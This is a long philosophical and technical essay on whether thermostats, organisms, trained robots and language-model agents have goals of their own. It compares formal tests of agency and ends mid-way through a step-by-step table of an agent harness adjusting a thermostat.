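In an engineered loop, the reference signal r usually comes from a person. Even a thermostat that protected its own battery would be keeping the room at a temperature its manufacturer had chosen. In cruise control, an example from Cziko's *The Things We Do* (2000), the driver presses the "set" button and the system takes the car's speed at that moment as its reference.

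*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) argues that the way engineers draw control systems misled a generation of psychologists. In a diagram that later writers copied from Norbert Wiener's 1948 book on cybernetics, an arrow marked "input" enters the loop from the left. Psychologists took it for a stimulus that reaches the senses, but it is the reference signal, which engineers draw as an input because people will operate the machine by setting it. William Powers, who had built control systems as a medical physicist and wanted to apply the same theory to living things, argues that organisms have no such input. In his account, processes inside organisms set their references, and an observer can only infer these from the conditions that the organism keeps bringing about.

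### Loops that set each other's references

Perceptual control theory explains behaviour by treating an organism as a large number of control loops. Each loop keeps a perception near its reference by varying what the organism does. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers gives the example of a driver in a crosswind, who keeps turning the wheel to whatever position keeps the view of the road through the windscreen the same.

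The loops form a hierarchy, in which higher loops act by setting the references of lower ones. Powers counts 600 to 800 loops at the lowest level of behaviour, each of which controls the sensed strain in one tendon. Suppose someone holds a 1 kg tray on one hand with the forearm level. If the tray is 30 cm from the elbow and the tendon pulls 4 cm from it, the tendon has to pull with about 75 newtons, ignoring the weight of the arm. A lower loop keeps the strain at its reference, s\*. An upper loop compares the height h at which the person sees the tray with the intended height h\*, and sets

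s\* = G(h\* − h)

If G is 150 newtons per centimetre, the tray rests half a centimetre below the intended height, because an error of that size sets s\* to 75 newtons. If someone then pours half a litre of water into a jug on the tray, holding the tray up takes 112.5 newtons. The lower loop alone would keep the strain at 75 newtons while the tray sank. But as the tray sinks, the upper loop raises s\*, and the tray comes to rest only 2.5 mm lower than before.

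Engineers build hierarchies like this too. Powers mentions a home thermostat with a small computer that lowers the set point from 68 °F (20 °C) in the daytime to 62 °F (about 17 °C) at night. Getting a reference from another part of the same system doesn't distinguish organisms from machines, so the important question is what sets the references at the top.

Powers (1960) attributed the highest reference to noise or to the random action of a separate system, but in a 1973 paper in *Science*, Powers held that organisms inherit their highest references. *Living Control Systems* describes how inherited references could shape behaviour that no gene specifies. The body has "intrinsic" references for quantities such as blood sugar, temperature and carbon dioxide in the blood. Powers credits these references to DNA "for lack of a better idea". When one of these quantities differs from its reference,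 a process called reorganisation makes random changes to the connections in the hierarchy, faster when the error is larger. When the error disappears, the changes stop and the latest connections remain. An animal could acquire many new goals this way, as long as pursuing them kept the intrinsic quantities at their references.

Nobody can directly adjust an inherited reference, but this can't be all that separates organisms from machines, because nobody can adjust an aquarium heater that the factory has sealed at 25 °C either. The manufacturer still chose that temperature. Outsiders can also influence human references. In another of Powers's examples, a worker turns a valve to hold a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch. That figure exists only in the worker's head, yet the production manager can change it with a phone call if the worker cooperates. Powers points out that in laboratory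 tests where people have to keep a cursor on a mark, a person can just as well hold it steadily to one side. The experimenter can then only stop the test and persuade the person to aim for the mark.

The theory is more successful at identifying the controller in a pair of coupled systems, which Beer's equations left open. Powers compares how strongly each side amplifies what reaches it. Under proportional control, the heated room settles at

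T = 0.9 r + 0.1 T_out

The room's heat loss depends on the outdoor temperature in the same way that the thermostat's heat output depends on the set point. The set point has nine times as much effect on where the room's temperature settles, because the thermostat supplies 900 W for each degree of error, while the room loses 100 W for each degree of difference from the outdoors. This is a good reason to call the thermostat the controller, but it doesn't establish whose goal the thermostat serves.

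### The person behind a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of the reference signal. Vedaie, Dalal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* that the reward implies a further agent, outside both the learner and its environment. Sutton and Barto write in their textbook that the reward is "your way of communicating" what you want the agent to achieve. Vedaie and colleagues conclude that "your" refers to whoever created the problem and decided how much each outcome was worth. Their framework therefore includes a teacher and a user as well as a learner and a controller.

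A learning thermostat shows what this person contributes. Suppose it receives, every hour,

reward = −(20 − T)² − c × (kilowatt-hours used)

When it is 0 °C outside, holding the heated room at temperature T takes 0.1 T kilowatts, so the reward is highest at T = 20 − 0.05 c, where c is the weight the reward gives to electricity use. If c is 10, the learner should settle on 19.5 °C, and if c is 60, on 17 °C. The learner can find out from experience how much electricity each degree uses, but not which value of c is right, because that depends on how much the owner minds the cold compared with the bill.

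The argument is convincing for systems that people build, but it doesn't show that every reward has an agent behind it. Any rule that assigns numbers to outcomes can serve as a reward, even one chosen by rolling dice. Some agents must also have goals that no other agent gave them, because otherwise each designer's goals would need a further designer, and so on without end.

### When a norm is the system's own

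Barandiaran and colleagues try to define such goals with their normativity condition. They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for a condition that a process has to meet. A norm is the system's own only if the system's organisation makes some outcomes failures for it. Being open to judgement is not enough, because an observer can judge any system by some standard.

A cell meets this condition because its processes must run in certain ways or it will fall apart. Some surroundings are therefore good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues add that norms can be stronger or weaker, and that an imbalance can matter to an agent without directly threatening its existence. The table compares a bacterium with a thermostat and with a robot trained with rewards to keep off a carpet.

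| System | Norm | What failure does to the system | What it would take to change the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keep the room at 20 °C | Nothing | Turning the dial |
| Trained robot | Keep off the carpet | Alters its connections during training, nothing afterwards | Changing the reward and training it again |
| Bacterium | Reach food | Its metabolism runs down | A different metabolism |

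The robot is the least obvious case, because failure during training does affect it. Even so, staying off the carpet is the programmer's norm rather than the robot's own. If the programmer reversed the sign of the reward, the same procedure would train the robot to seek out the carpet, and the robot would be no worse off. A bacterium is different because no such change could make starvation good for it.

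A candle flame casts doubt on the condition. The flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, and a draught can put it out, yet it sounds odd to say that a flame in a draught has failed at something. The asymmetry condition probably excludes the flame, because the flame does nothing to shield itself from the draught. But then failure depends on whether a system regulates itself, as well as on whether it can fall apart. Barandiaran and colleagues also leave open how a system can respond to its own norms when these depend on its whole organisation.

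### A robot that instructs itself and a robot with preferences

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) use a simulation to show why it is a mistake to try to give a machine goals of its own by adding a part that issues them. They first took a version of Beer's agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, and gave it an external switch. The agent had to catch circles when the switch was at 0 and diamonds when it was at 1. Its sensors registered only whether something was in front of them, but it could spread them out or draw them together. After artificial evolution, the best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time.

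Di Paolo and Iizuka then connected the switch to a circuit of two neurons inside the agent. The circuit oscillated when nothing was in view and settled at a high or low value when an object appeared, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now approached some circles and diamonds and avoided others. Its choice depended both on its internal state and on when and where the object appeared, so an observer might have called it capricious.

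Di Paolo and Iizuka nevertheless reject this agent as a model of autonomy. The circuit could just as well operate the switch remotely from another room. It has replaced the person who used to set the switch, and a system controlled by one of its parts is still a controlled system. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how a whole system is organised, and that designers can't add it as one more function.

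The remote control does not settle the question, since a surgeon could in principle link part of a brain to the rest by radio. A better reason is that it makes no difference to the circuit or the agent whether the agent catches circles or diamonds. The same is true of the thermostat with the night-time computer. The argument also raises a difficulty for Powers, because his hierarchy consists of parts that set goals for other parts. But reorganisation ties that hierarchy to the state of the whole body, and the two-neuron circuit has no comparable link.

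The second robot has no part that chooses. It relies on homeostatic adaptation, a method in which a network alters its own connections whenever its neurons' firing rates leave certain ranges:

change in the connection from neuron i to neuron j = δ × z_i × p(z_j)

Here z_i and z_j are the two firing rates and δ is a constant. The function p is zero while neuron j stays within its permitted ranges, so the connection does not change strength.

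The simulated robot had wheels and separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Each neuron had two permitted ranges, one for each light. The evolutionary process favoured robots that could approach either light while keeping each neuron in its range for that light.

The researchers then showed a robot both lights at once, 100 times in a row, with the lights in random positions. It went to B about 25 times, then to A about 35 times, and then switched back to B. To see how firm these preferences were, they took the robot's state at four points in the series and tested each state with many other light positions.

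| Point in the series | Where the robot went |
|---|---|
| 20th presentation | To B, almost wherever the lights were |
| 25th | To A or B, depending on their positions |
| 50th | To A, with few exceptions |
| 95th | To A or B, depending on their positions |

In another test, they swapped lights A and B while the robot was heading for A. If the robot was still far away, it turned and followed A to its new position. If it had nearly arrived, it carried on to B, which was now just in front of it.

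Di Paolo and Iizuka think this alternation between commitment and openness comes closer to autonomous behaviour. They also think it gives us reason to stop asking whether a choice came from inside or outside, because both always contribute, though a change in the surroundings can alter the choice more easily at some times than at others. But they don't claim that the robot is autonomous. The permitted ranges are fixed and rather arbitrary, and light matters to the robot only because the selection process linked it to those ranges, whereas food matters to an animal because its metabolism depends on it. Neither light does the robot any good, so by the normativity condition it has inclinations but no goals of its own.

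### The objection from evolution

Evolution gave organisms their references much as a designer gives a machine its set point. Powers comes close to saying this when he traces the intrinsic references to DNA and a billion years of evolution. Bacteria did not choose to need sugar, so if 20 °C is not the thermostat's own goal because it came from outside, finding sugar is not the bacterium's own goal either.

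One reply is that evolution has no goals, unlike a designer. Di Paolo and Iizuka note that natural evolution works on organisms that are already autonomous, while artificial evolution scores candidates by a measure the designer chose. They describe an experiment in which a robot had to find a goal that it couldn't see from a distance. A light stood near the goal in half of the cases and far from it in the other half, so the robot had to learn which case it was in. Robots that earned points only for reaching the goal evolved to ignore the light and follow a fixed routine, such as always going left, which worked half the time. They evolved to use the light only after the researchers gave extra points for approaching it in the early generations. Sugar matters to bacteria without anyone having decided that it should, as people did with the light for these robots.

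This difference is real, but it doesn't resolve the objection. A thermostat that formed by accident would have no designer, and 20 °C would still not be its own goal.

A better reply distinguishes between where a norm came from and what keeps it in force now. Suppose chemists assembled an exact copy of a bacterium from bottled ingredients to clean up an oil spill. It would have no ancestors, and its makers would have a purpose for it. But it would starve without food just as a natural bacterium would, so finding food would be its own norm to the same degree. By contrast, a thermostat's set point depends on the position of the dial, and the thermostat continues to exist whether or not it reaches that temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues already accept that social norms come partly from other people, although the individual adopts them and succeeds or fails by them.

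If we accept this reply, organisms differ from machines because they depend on meeting their references, and no longer because nobody else set those references. This criterion has trouble with goals that evolution has given organisms even though pursuing them harms the organism. Most Pacific salmon, for example, stop eating on their way upriver and die soon after they spawn. If a norm is the salmon's own only because it helps sustain the salmon, then spawning is not one of the salmon's goals, which is hard to believe of an animal that leaps up waterfalls to do it. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that sustain something other than metabolism, such as a habit, but the salmon's habits also end when it dies after spawning.

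## How to test whether a system is an agent or a controller

Two biologists could agree on every fact about a salmon's life and still disagree about whether spawning is one of its goals. A formal test of agency might avoid such disputes, because it starts from something a researcher can record or change and uses a rule set in advance to decide whether the system is an agent. Researchers have proposed several such tests since 2018, and they give different results for the thermostat.

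### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the best shape for blocking a pipe. The firm would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would keep its shape if the pipe were wider.

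Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

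The mouse has a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese if it tries to go right, but only 0.30 if it tries to go left. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It should also go left if the original probability is kept but the ice makes it slip the wrong way three times out of four.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first changes the second. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. A row of falling dominoes has the same kind of graph, so these arrows aren't enough to identify an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable that describes how the ordinary variable depends on the ones before it. The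 mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

Mechanisms can also affect one another. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, so an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the policy, opposite to the ordinary arrows. Dominoes have no such arrow, because changing how the last domino falls doesn't affect how the first one pushes.

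To find these arrows, an experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and sees whether the other responds. A change to a mechanism has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial changes its position but not the mechanism. Each arrow between mechanisms then has to pass two checks:

- The policy still responds when the experimenter removes everything that the outcome leads to. The mouse stops caring about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. It cares about the cheese for its own sake.
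- The policy stops responding when the experimenter removes all the effects of the action. If the mouse's choice no longer moved it, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved.

An arrow that passes both checks leads from a goal to a decision. The procedure produces a graph that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and shows which decisions and goals belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph under certain assumptions, such as that agents always choose the best policy available and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way the agents can respond to.

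In the heated room, the action is the signal to the heater and the goal is a comfortable temperature. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, so that "on" now makes the room colder. At 18 °C the thermostat signals "on", the room cools, and the thermostat keeps signalling "on". Its policy has not changed, so it is not an agent by this definition. But if its designer had known that "on" would cool the room, the designer would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Similarly, they treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because it no longer changes.

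The dial alone does not make the thermostat an agent. Turning it from 20 °C to 22 °C changes both what counts as success and the thermostat's policy. But the dial would change the policy in the same way if someone had disconnected the heater, so the arrow fails the second check.

This test separates systems that can revise their policies from those that can't, which is different from separating agents from controllers. It excludes the thermostat, but an adaptive controller that keeps estimating how its signals affect the temperature could discover the cooling unit, reverse its signals, and pass without its designer. A Q-learning program also passes while it is still learning. A bacterium whose swimming is a fixed response to chemicals is Barandiaran and colleagues' clearest case of an agent, but it would probably fail unless we also counted the evolution that produced it. The definition of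 *functional agency* in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly requires that a system can adapt its behaviour when its model of outcomes changes.

Counting agents is also difficult with this procedure. In a common reinforcement learning design, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward they will bring. The procedure finds two agents when the graph includes all the variables, because the actor's goal is a high score from the critic and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction, but it finds only one when the graph includes fewer variables. It also merges a person and a robot helper into a single agent if they share a goal.

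### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

Researchers often have only a record of what a system did and cannot experiment on it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a test for such records. It starts from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical workings, or we can treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a thrown stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained.

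The test compares two explanations of the same record of inputs and outputs. If the system is a device, some rule links what it receives to what it does. If it is an agent, it has some goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Orseau and colleagues give the two explanations equal odds at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is their probability averaged over all the rules.

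They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. The agent explanation is that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives −ln(probability) for each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

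| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with 92% probability |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely as the other. The random moves show a weakness of the method. Neither explanation fits them well, but the formula divides all the probability between the two, so a small difference gives one of them a fairly high probability.

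The classification can also depend on which goals the researcher allows. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It scored 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a single goal, so it would be classified as a device. But it scored 30.30 as an agent that may occasionally switch goals, so it is classified as an agent when that option is included.

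The result for the thermostat is close to a tie. Dennett described it as the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. Orseau and colleagues put it on the "knife edge" because "start heating when the temperature is below the set point" is about as simple a description as "keep the temperature close to the set point". Both descriptions predict the same signals in an ordinary winter, so a longer record won't help decide between them.

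Replacing the heater with a cooling unit would break the tie. At 18 °C, the mechanical description predicts "on", while a goal-seeker that knew about the replacement would choose "off". If each description allows for one mistake in a hundred, a single "on" signal makes the mechanical description 99 times as likely as the goal-based one. This supports Kenton and colleagues' criticism that the method considers only what a system actually does, and so may count something like the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also point out that in very simple settings, such as a single choice between two options, the behaviour is already so easy to describe that a goal cannot shorten the description.

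The two tests differ most clearly on trained programs that no longer learn. Orseau and colleagues discuss the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the position on the board. But a mechanical description of it would be a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, which is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a network like this is generally not an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if someone changed the rules so that its usual moves lost. Both verdicts are reasonable, because "it wants to win at Go" is the best short description of what the network does under the usual rules but would be misleading about what it would do under others.

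### Looking at how a system transforms its input

Behaviour alone cannot establish agency, according to Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. Systems with very different internal workings can behave alike, and circumstances can hide what a system is able to do, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. Kagan and colleagues therefore look at how a system transforms its input I into a response R, and distinguish three classes:

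Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

Class II: R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III: R_t = 𝒯_t[I_t] + ε_t, where 𝒯_{t+1} = G(𝒯_t, R_t)

In all three classes, ε is random noise. A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input by a factor α that doesn't depend on that input, so anyone who knows α can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation 𝒯 that cannot be reversed in this way, and it may have a memory. In a Class III system, a rule G changes the transformation in response to what the system has done before. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are.

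The simulations included one system of each class. The Class I system was a simple thermostat. The Class II system was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The Class III system was a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline, as sensory receptors do.

The test for memory plotted each system's output against a regularly varying input. If the plot forms a loop, the same input produces different outputs depending on what came before. The test for changes in the transformation gradually raised the input's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the system's sensitivity in overlapping four-second stretches. The output's lag behind the input was also measured when the input changed sign.

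| System | Plot of output against input | Sensitivity | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fixed lines, no loop | Constant | Zero |
| Memristor | A loop that repeats | Constant after it settles | Small and fixed |
| Adaptive memristor | A loop that drifts | Rises at higher frequencies | Grows over time |

These results show that the measures can distinguish three systems whose equations are already known. They are weaker evidence about thermostats, because the simulated one has little in common with the one in the heated room. An outside signal switches the simulated thermostat between two settings on a regular schedule, regardless of its input. The on/off thermostat in the heated room can be either on or off at 20 °C, so its plot forms a loop, and the signal "on" doesn't determine the exact temperature. Both facts put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under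 Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, engineers' slang for the same thing, under Class II.

The thermostat doesn't meet the condition for agency in either class, so this confusion doesn't affect the verdict. But a controller that retunes itself according to its own earlier results is in Class III, so the condition doesn't exclude all controllers. It also doesn't require the changes to be useful. Suppose a thermostat's metal strip loses a little springiness every time it switches. The thermostat's earlier responses then change how it transforms its input, which fits the equation for Class III. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude the worn strip, because the wear doesn't depend on how switching affects the room.

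Kagan and colleagues' measures also rely only on inputs and outputs, so they are still behavioural evidence in a broad sense. They are more informative than an ordinary record of behaviour because the researcher chooses the inputs. Albantakis's causal measures better address the objection that behaviour can mislead, because they use the connections between an agent's internal units.

### Why having a model does not make a system an agent

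One possible test is whether a system has a model of its surroundings, as an agent would, or merely reacts, as a controller would. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in 1970 that would rule out this test. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, in the sense that it behaves like a simplified copy of it. But Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and that researchers have built many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

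Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator by using a different notion of a model. A regulator has a model, in their sense, if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment. Let x be the regulator's state and y the environment's state. The observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y), which are the acceptable situations. The regulator is a good one if G contains a set R of at least one pair such that, once the system is in R, it stays there. In state x, the regulator's belief is then that the environment is in one of the states

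ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

In a simplified version of the heated room, the temperature is always a whole number of degrees. In each time step, it rises by one degree if the heater is on and falls by one degree if the heater is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is. The good set contains all the situations in which the room is between 19 °C and 21 °C.

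If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, it warms to 20 °C and then 21 °C, cools to 20 °C and then 19 °C, and starts again. R therefore contains four pairs: (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20). This gives

ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}

An observer can thus interpret the thermostat in its "on" state as believing that the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C. These beliefs also update correctly. Someone who believed this and knew that the heater was on would expect 20 °C or 21 °C at the next step. If the sensor then reports that the room has reached 21 °C, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief includes 21 °C. If the sensor reports that the room is between the two limits, the room must be at 20 °C. The thermostat stays on, so its belief is still "19 °C or 20 °C", which is less precise than it could be but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information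 in this way.

Their theorem states that a system is a good regulator exactly when an interpretation of this kind is possible and the beliefs always imply that the goal is being met. It applies to a thermostat that regulates a room, an organism that regulates its own body temperature, and even a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue, is at the other extreme.

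Every controller that works has a model in this sense, so having one doesn't separate agents from controllers. Neither does how detailed the model is. Engineers have used Kalman filters since the 1960s to keep an explicit estimate of a plant's state and correct it with every measurement, and some of the resulting controllers have much more detailed models than a bacterium seems to need.

We can also swap the roles and interpret the room as having beliefs about the thermostat. At 19 °C it would believe that the heater is on, at 21 °C that it is off, and at 20 °C it would be undecided. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are almost symmetric between the two halves of the system, and that the observer decides to treat one of them as an agent. Beer's equations for coupled systems have the same symmetry.

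The table compares the verdicts on an ordinary thermostat with those on one that retunes itself.

| Approach | What the researcher needs | On-off thermostat | Self-tuning thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the actions do | Experiments on the system's mechanisms | Agent only together with its designer | Agent, if it can detect the change |
| Compare two explanations | A record of behaviour, possible rules and possible goals | Close to even odds | Probably more agent-like, since its rule takes longer to describe |
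| Classify the information processing | Responses to chosen inputs | Not an agent | Could be an agent |
| Interpret states as beliefs | Equations for both halves and a good set | Has a model | Has a model |

### What an observer has to choose

To use any of these approaches, the researcher must first choose, for example, whether to include the designer or which goals to consider. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency requires such choices. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four properties and argue that each depends on a choice. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

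An observer has to choose a system's boundary before calling it an agent. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could include the random-number generator and all the network's layers, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues note that this choice can affect important quantities, including which policy is best. In the heated room, the heater can be on either side of the boundary, much as in Sutton and Barto's account.

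Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal graph. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. If a graph includes all three, their procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If the graph omits only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits only the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but its goal is the thermometer. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because the thermometer's mechanism means different things in different graphs. The mechanism describes how a factory turns blueprints into thermometers if the graph includes the blueprint, and which thermometer gets made if it doesn't.

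Any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat whose output is stuck at 20 °C aims to produce exactly that output. A reward that is always zero is consistent with every behaviour, because every action scores the same. Observers therefore need a principle for excluding empty goals, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help predict behaviour.

Finally, an observer has to choose which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. An on-off thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change. With integral control, whether the rule seems to change depends on what the observer can see. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a fault halves the heater's output. The running total of the error grows until the room is back at 20 °C, and the controller, which used to call for 2,000 W at that temperature, now calls for 4,000 W. An observer who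 sees only temperatures and commands would conclude that the rule has changed, while one who also sees the running total would conclude that only an input to the rule has changed.

### Whether this makes agency arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their examples show that an observer often has several reasonable frames to choose from, but not that all frames are equally good or that the answer within a frame is a matter of opinion. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the train or the track, but once that is specified, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, an existing thermostat won't adapt to a cooling unit, but the thermostat together with its designer would have. Both statements are true whoever makes them, and they don't conflict because they concern different systems.

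Virgo and colleagues' framework also limits how an observer can interpret a system. For example, an observer would be wrong to claim that the simplified thermostat is keeping the room between 24 °C and 26 °C. Wherever the room starts in that range, the thermostat soon turns the heater off or leaves it off, and the temperature falls below 24 °C, so no regulating set exists for that goal. Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

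Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, and they leave open how to choose between them. Someone who wants a thermostat to count as an agent can therefore look for a frame in which it does.

One safeguard is to state the frame along with the result. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to several declared choices, including which details an observer records and over what length of time, and compares systems only when these choices match. For example, if we leave out the designers of both thermostats, the self-tuning one can pass Kenton and colleagues' test while the ordinary one fails, but both pass if we include the designers. The test can therefore detect the real difference between the thermostats in only one of the two frames.

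Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because they think it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The example of speed suggests that this doesn't follow, since speed depends on a frame of reference but is still objective. Their own measures also depend on choices, such as which signals to treat as input and output and how long to observe. They estimated sensitivity over four-second stretches, and a controller that retunes itself once a season would look like a Class II system at that timescale.

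### The reply that an agent draws its own boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the idea that the observer chooses the boundary. They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, so an observer can be wrong about where it ends. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise argues that purposive systems, from protocells to humans, require concepts such as norms and reasons. This view leaves less to the observer than that of Virgo and colleagues, who describe an agent's norms as belonging to the observer as much as to the agent.

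Barandiaran and colleagues argue that each observer would need a further observer. This shows only that some agents must have a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer, not that all of them do. People might be agents in their own right, while a thermostat is an agent only relative to a frame that people have chosen.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) sets out a criterion called operational closure, which can be used to find a boundary that a system produces itself. Each process in the system must depend partly on other processes in the system, and other processes in the system must depend on it. For the cell made of three reactions, this criterion includes the reactions and excludes the food supply without referring to anyone's purposes.

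Taken literally, though, the criterion might also fit the heated room. The metal strip bends because the room has cooled, the heater comes on because the strip has bent, and the room warms because the heater is on. Supporters of the criterion add that the system must be precarious, meaning it must keep working to preserve its identity. The thermostat and its room aren't precarious, because the strip stays in one piece even if the heater never works again.

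An observer still has to choose a timescale. A membrane survives for a while after the reactions stop, so it doesn't seem to depend on them over one second, but it does over a longer period. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) build timescale into their theory in *A Matter of Time*, describing living organisation as a set of constraints that act, decay and form again at different speeds. They want claims about agency to specify a scale and to be open to refutation by experiment. They also insist on distinguishing norms that a system generates from functions that a user gives it, which frame-dependence seems to make harder. They argue that we can no longer make this distinction if we call something an agent whenever an observer can name a state it prefers.

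Another objection is that tests based on an observer's point of view can predict behaviour without explaining it. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, trace this approach to a 2016 paper by Simon McGregor, who had criticised Barandiaran and colleagues' definition as hard to formalise mathematically. Ohmura and colleagues want to know what inside a system starts an action, and think the intentional stance can't reveal this. The near tie over the thermostat supports them, because a rule and a goal predicted the same signals. They also apply the objection to Kenton and colleagues' work, which seems less fair, since that test intervenes on mechanisms to check whether an action's effects help shape the policy behind it.

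The cell and the thermostat differ even though the observer chooses the timescale. An observer who watches the cell for long enough will find that its reactions and membrane maintain each other, whatever the observer is interested in. With the thermostat, the strip will corrode and the heater will burn out over decades, and neither will have done anything to renew the other. Only a wider boundary that included the people who repair them would contain processes that renew them.

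## What the distinction does for defining artificial agents

Most programs that companies now sell as agents contain a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. People maintain the computers that run these programs, just as they repair a thermostat and its heater. But a thermostat follows one rule, while a language-model agent can search the web, write software or reorganise someone's calendar. Definitions of agency that give the same answer for a thermostat can therefore give different answers for these newer systems.

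### One run, step by step

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. Developers make an agent by adding other software, known as a harness, which sends text to the model, carries out the actions that its output requests and sends back the results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write this as a control loop:

a_t ~ π(· | c_t)

c_{t+1} = f(c_t, a_t, o_t)

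The context c_t is all the text available to the model at step t. The model π assigns probabilities to possible actions, and the software samples the action a_t from them. The observation o_t is what comes back after the action, and the function f adds it to the context. In control engineering terms, the context is the state, the model is the regulator and the observation is the feedback.

Suppose the owner of the heated room types, "The room is cold when I get up, please fix it." The harness has access to the thermostat's log and timer.

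| Step | What happens | What starts it or keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The owner types the request | Owner |
| Model call | The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model's output asks for last week's temperatures | Harness |
| Tool use | The harness reads the thermostat's log | Harness, because of the model's output |
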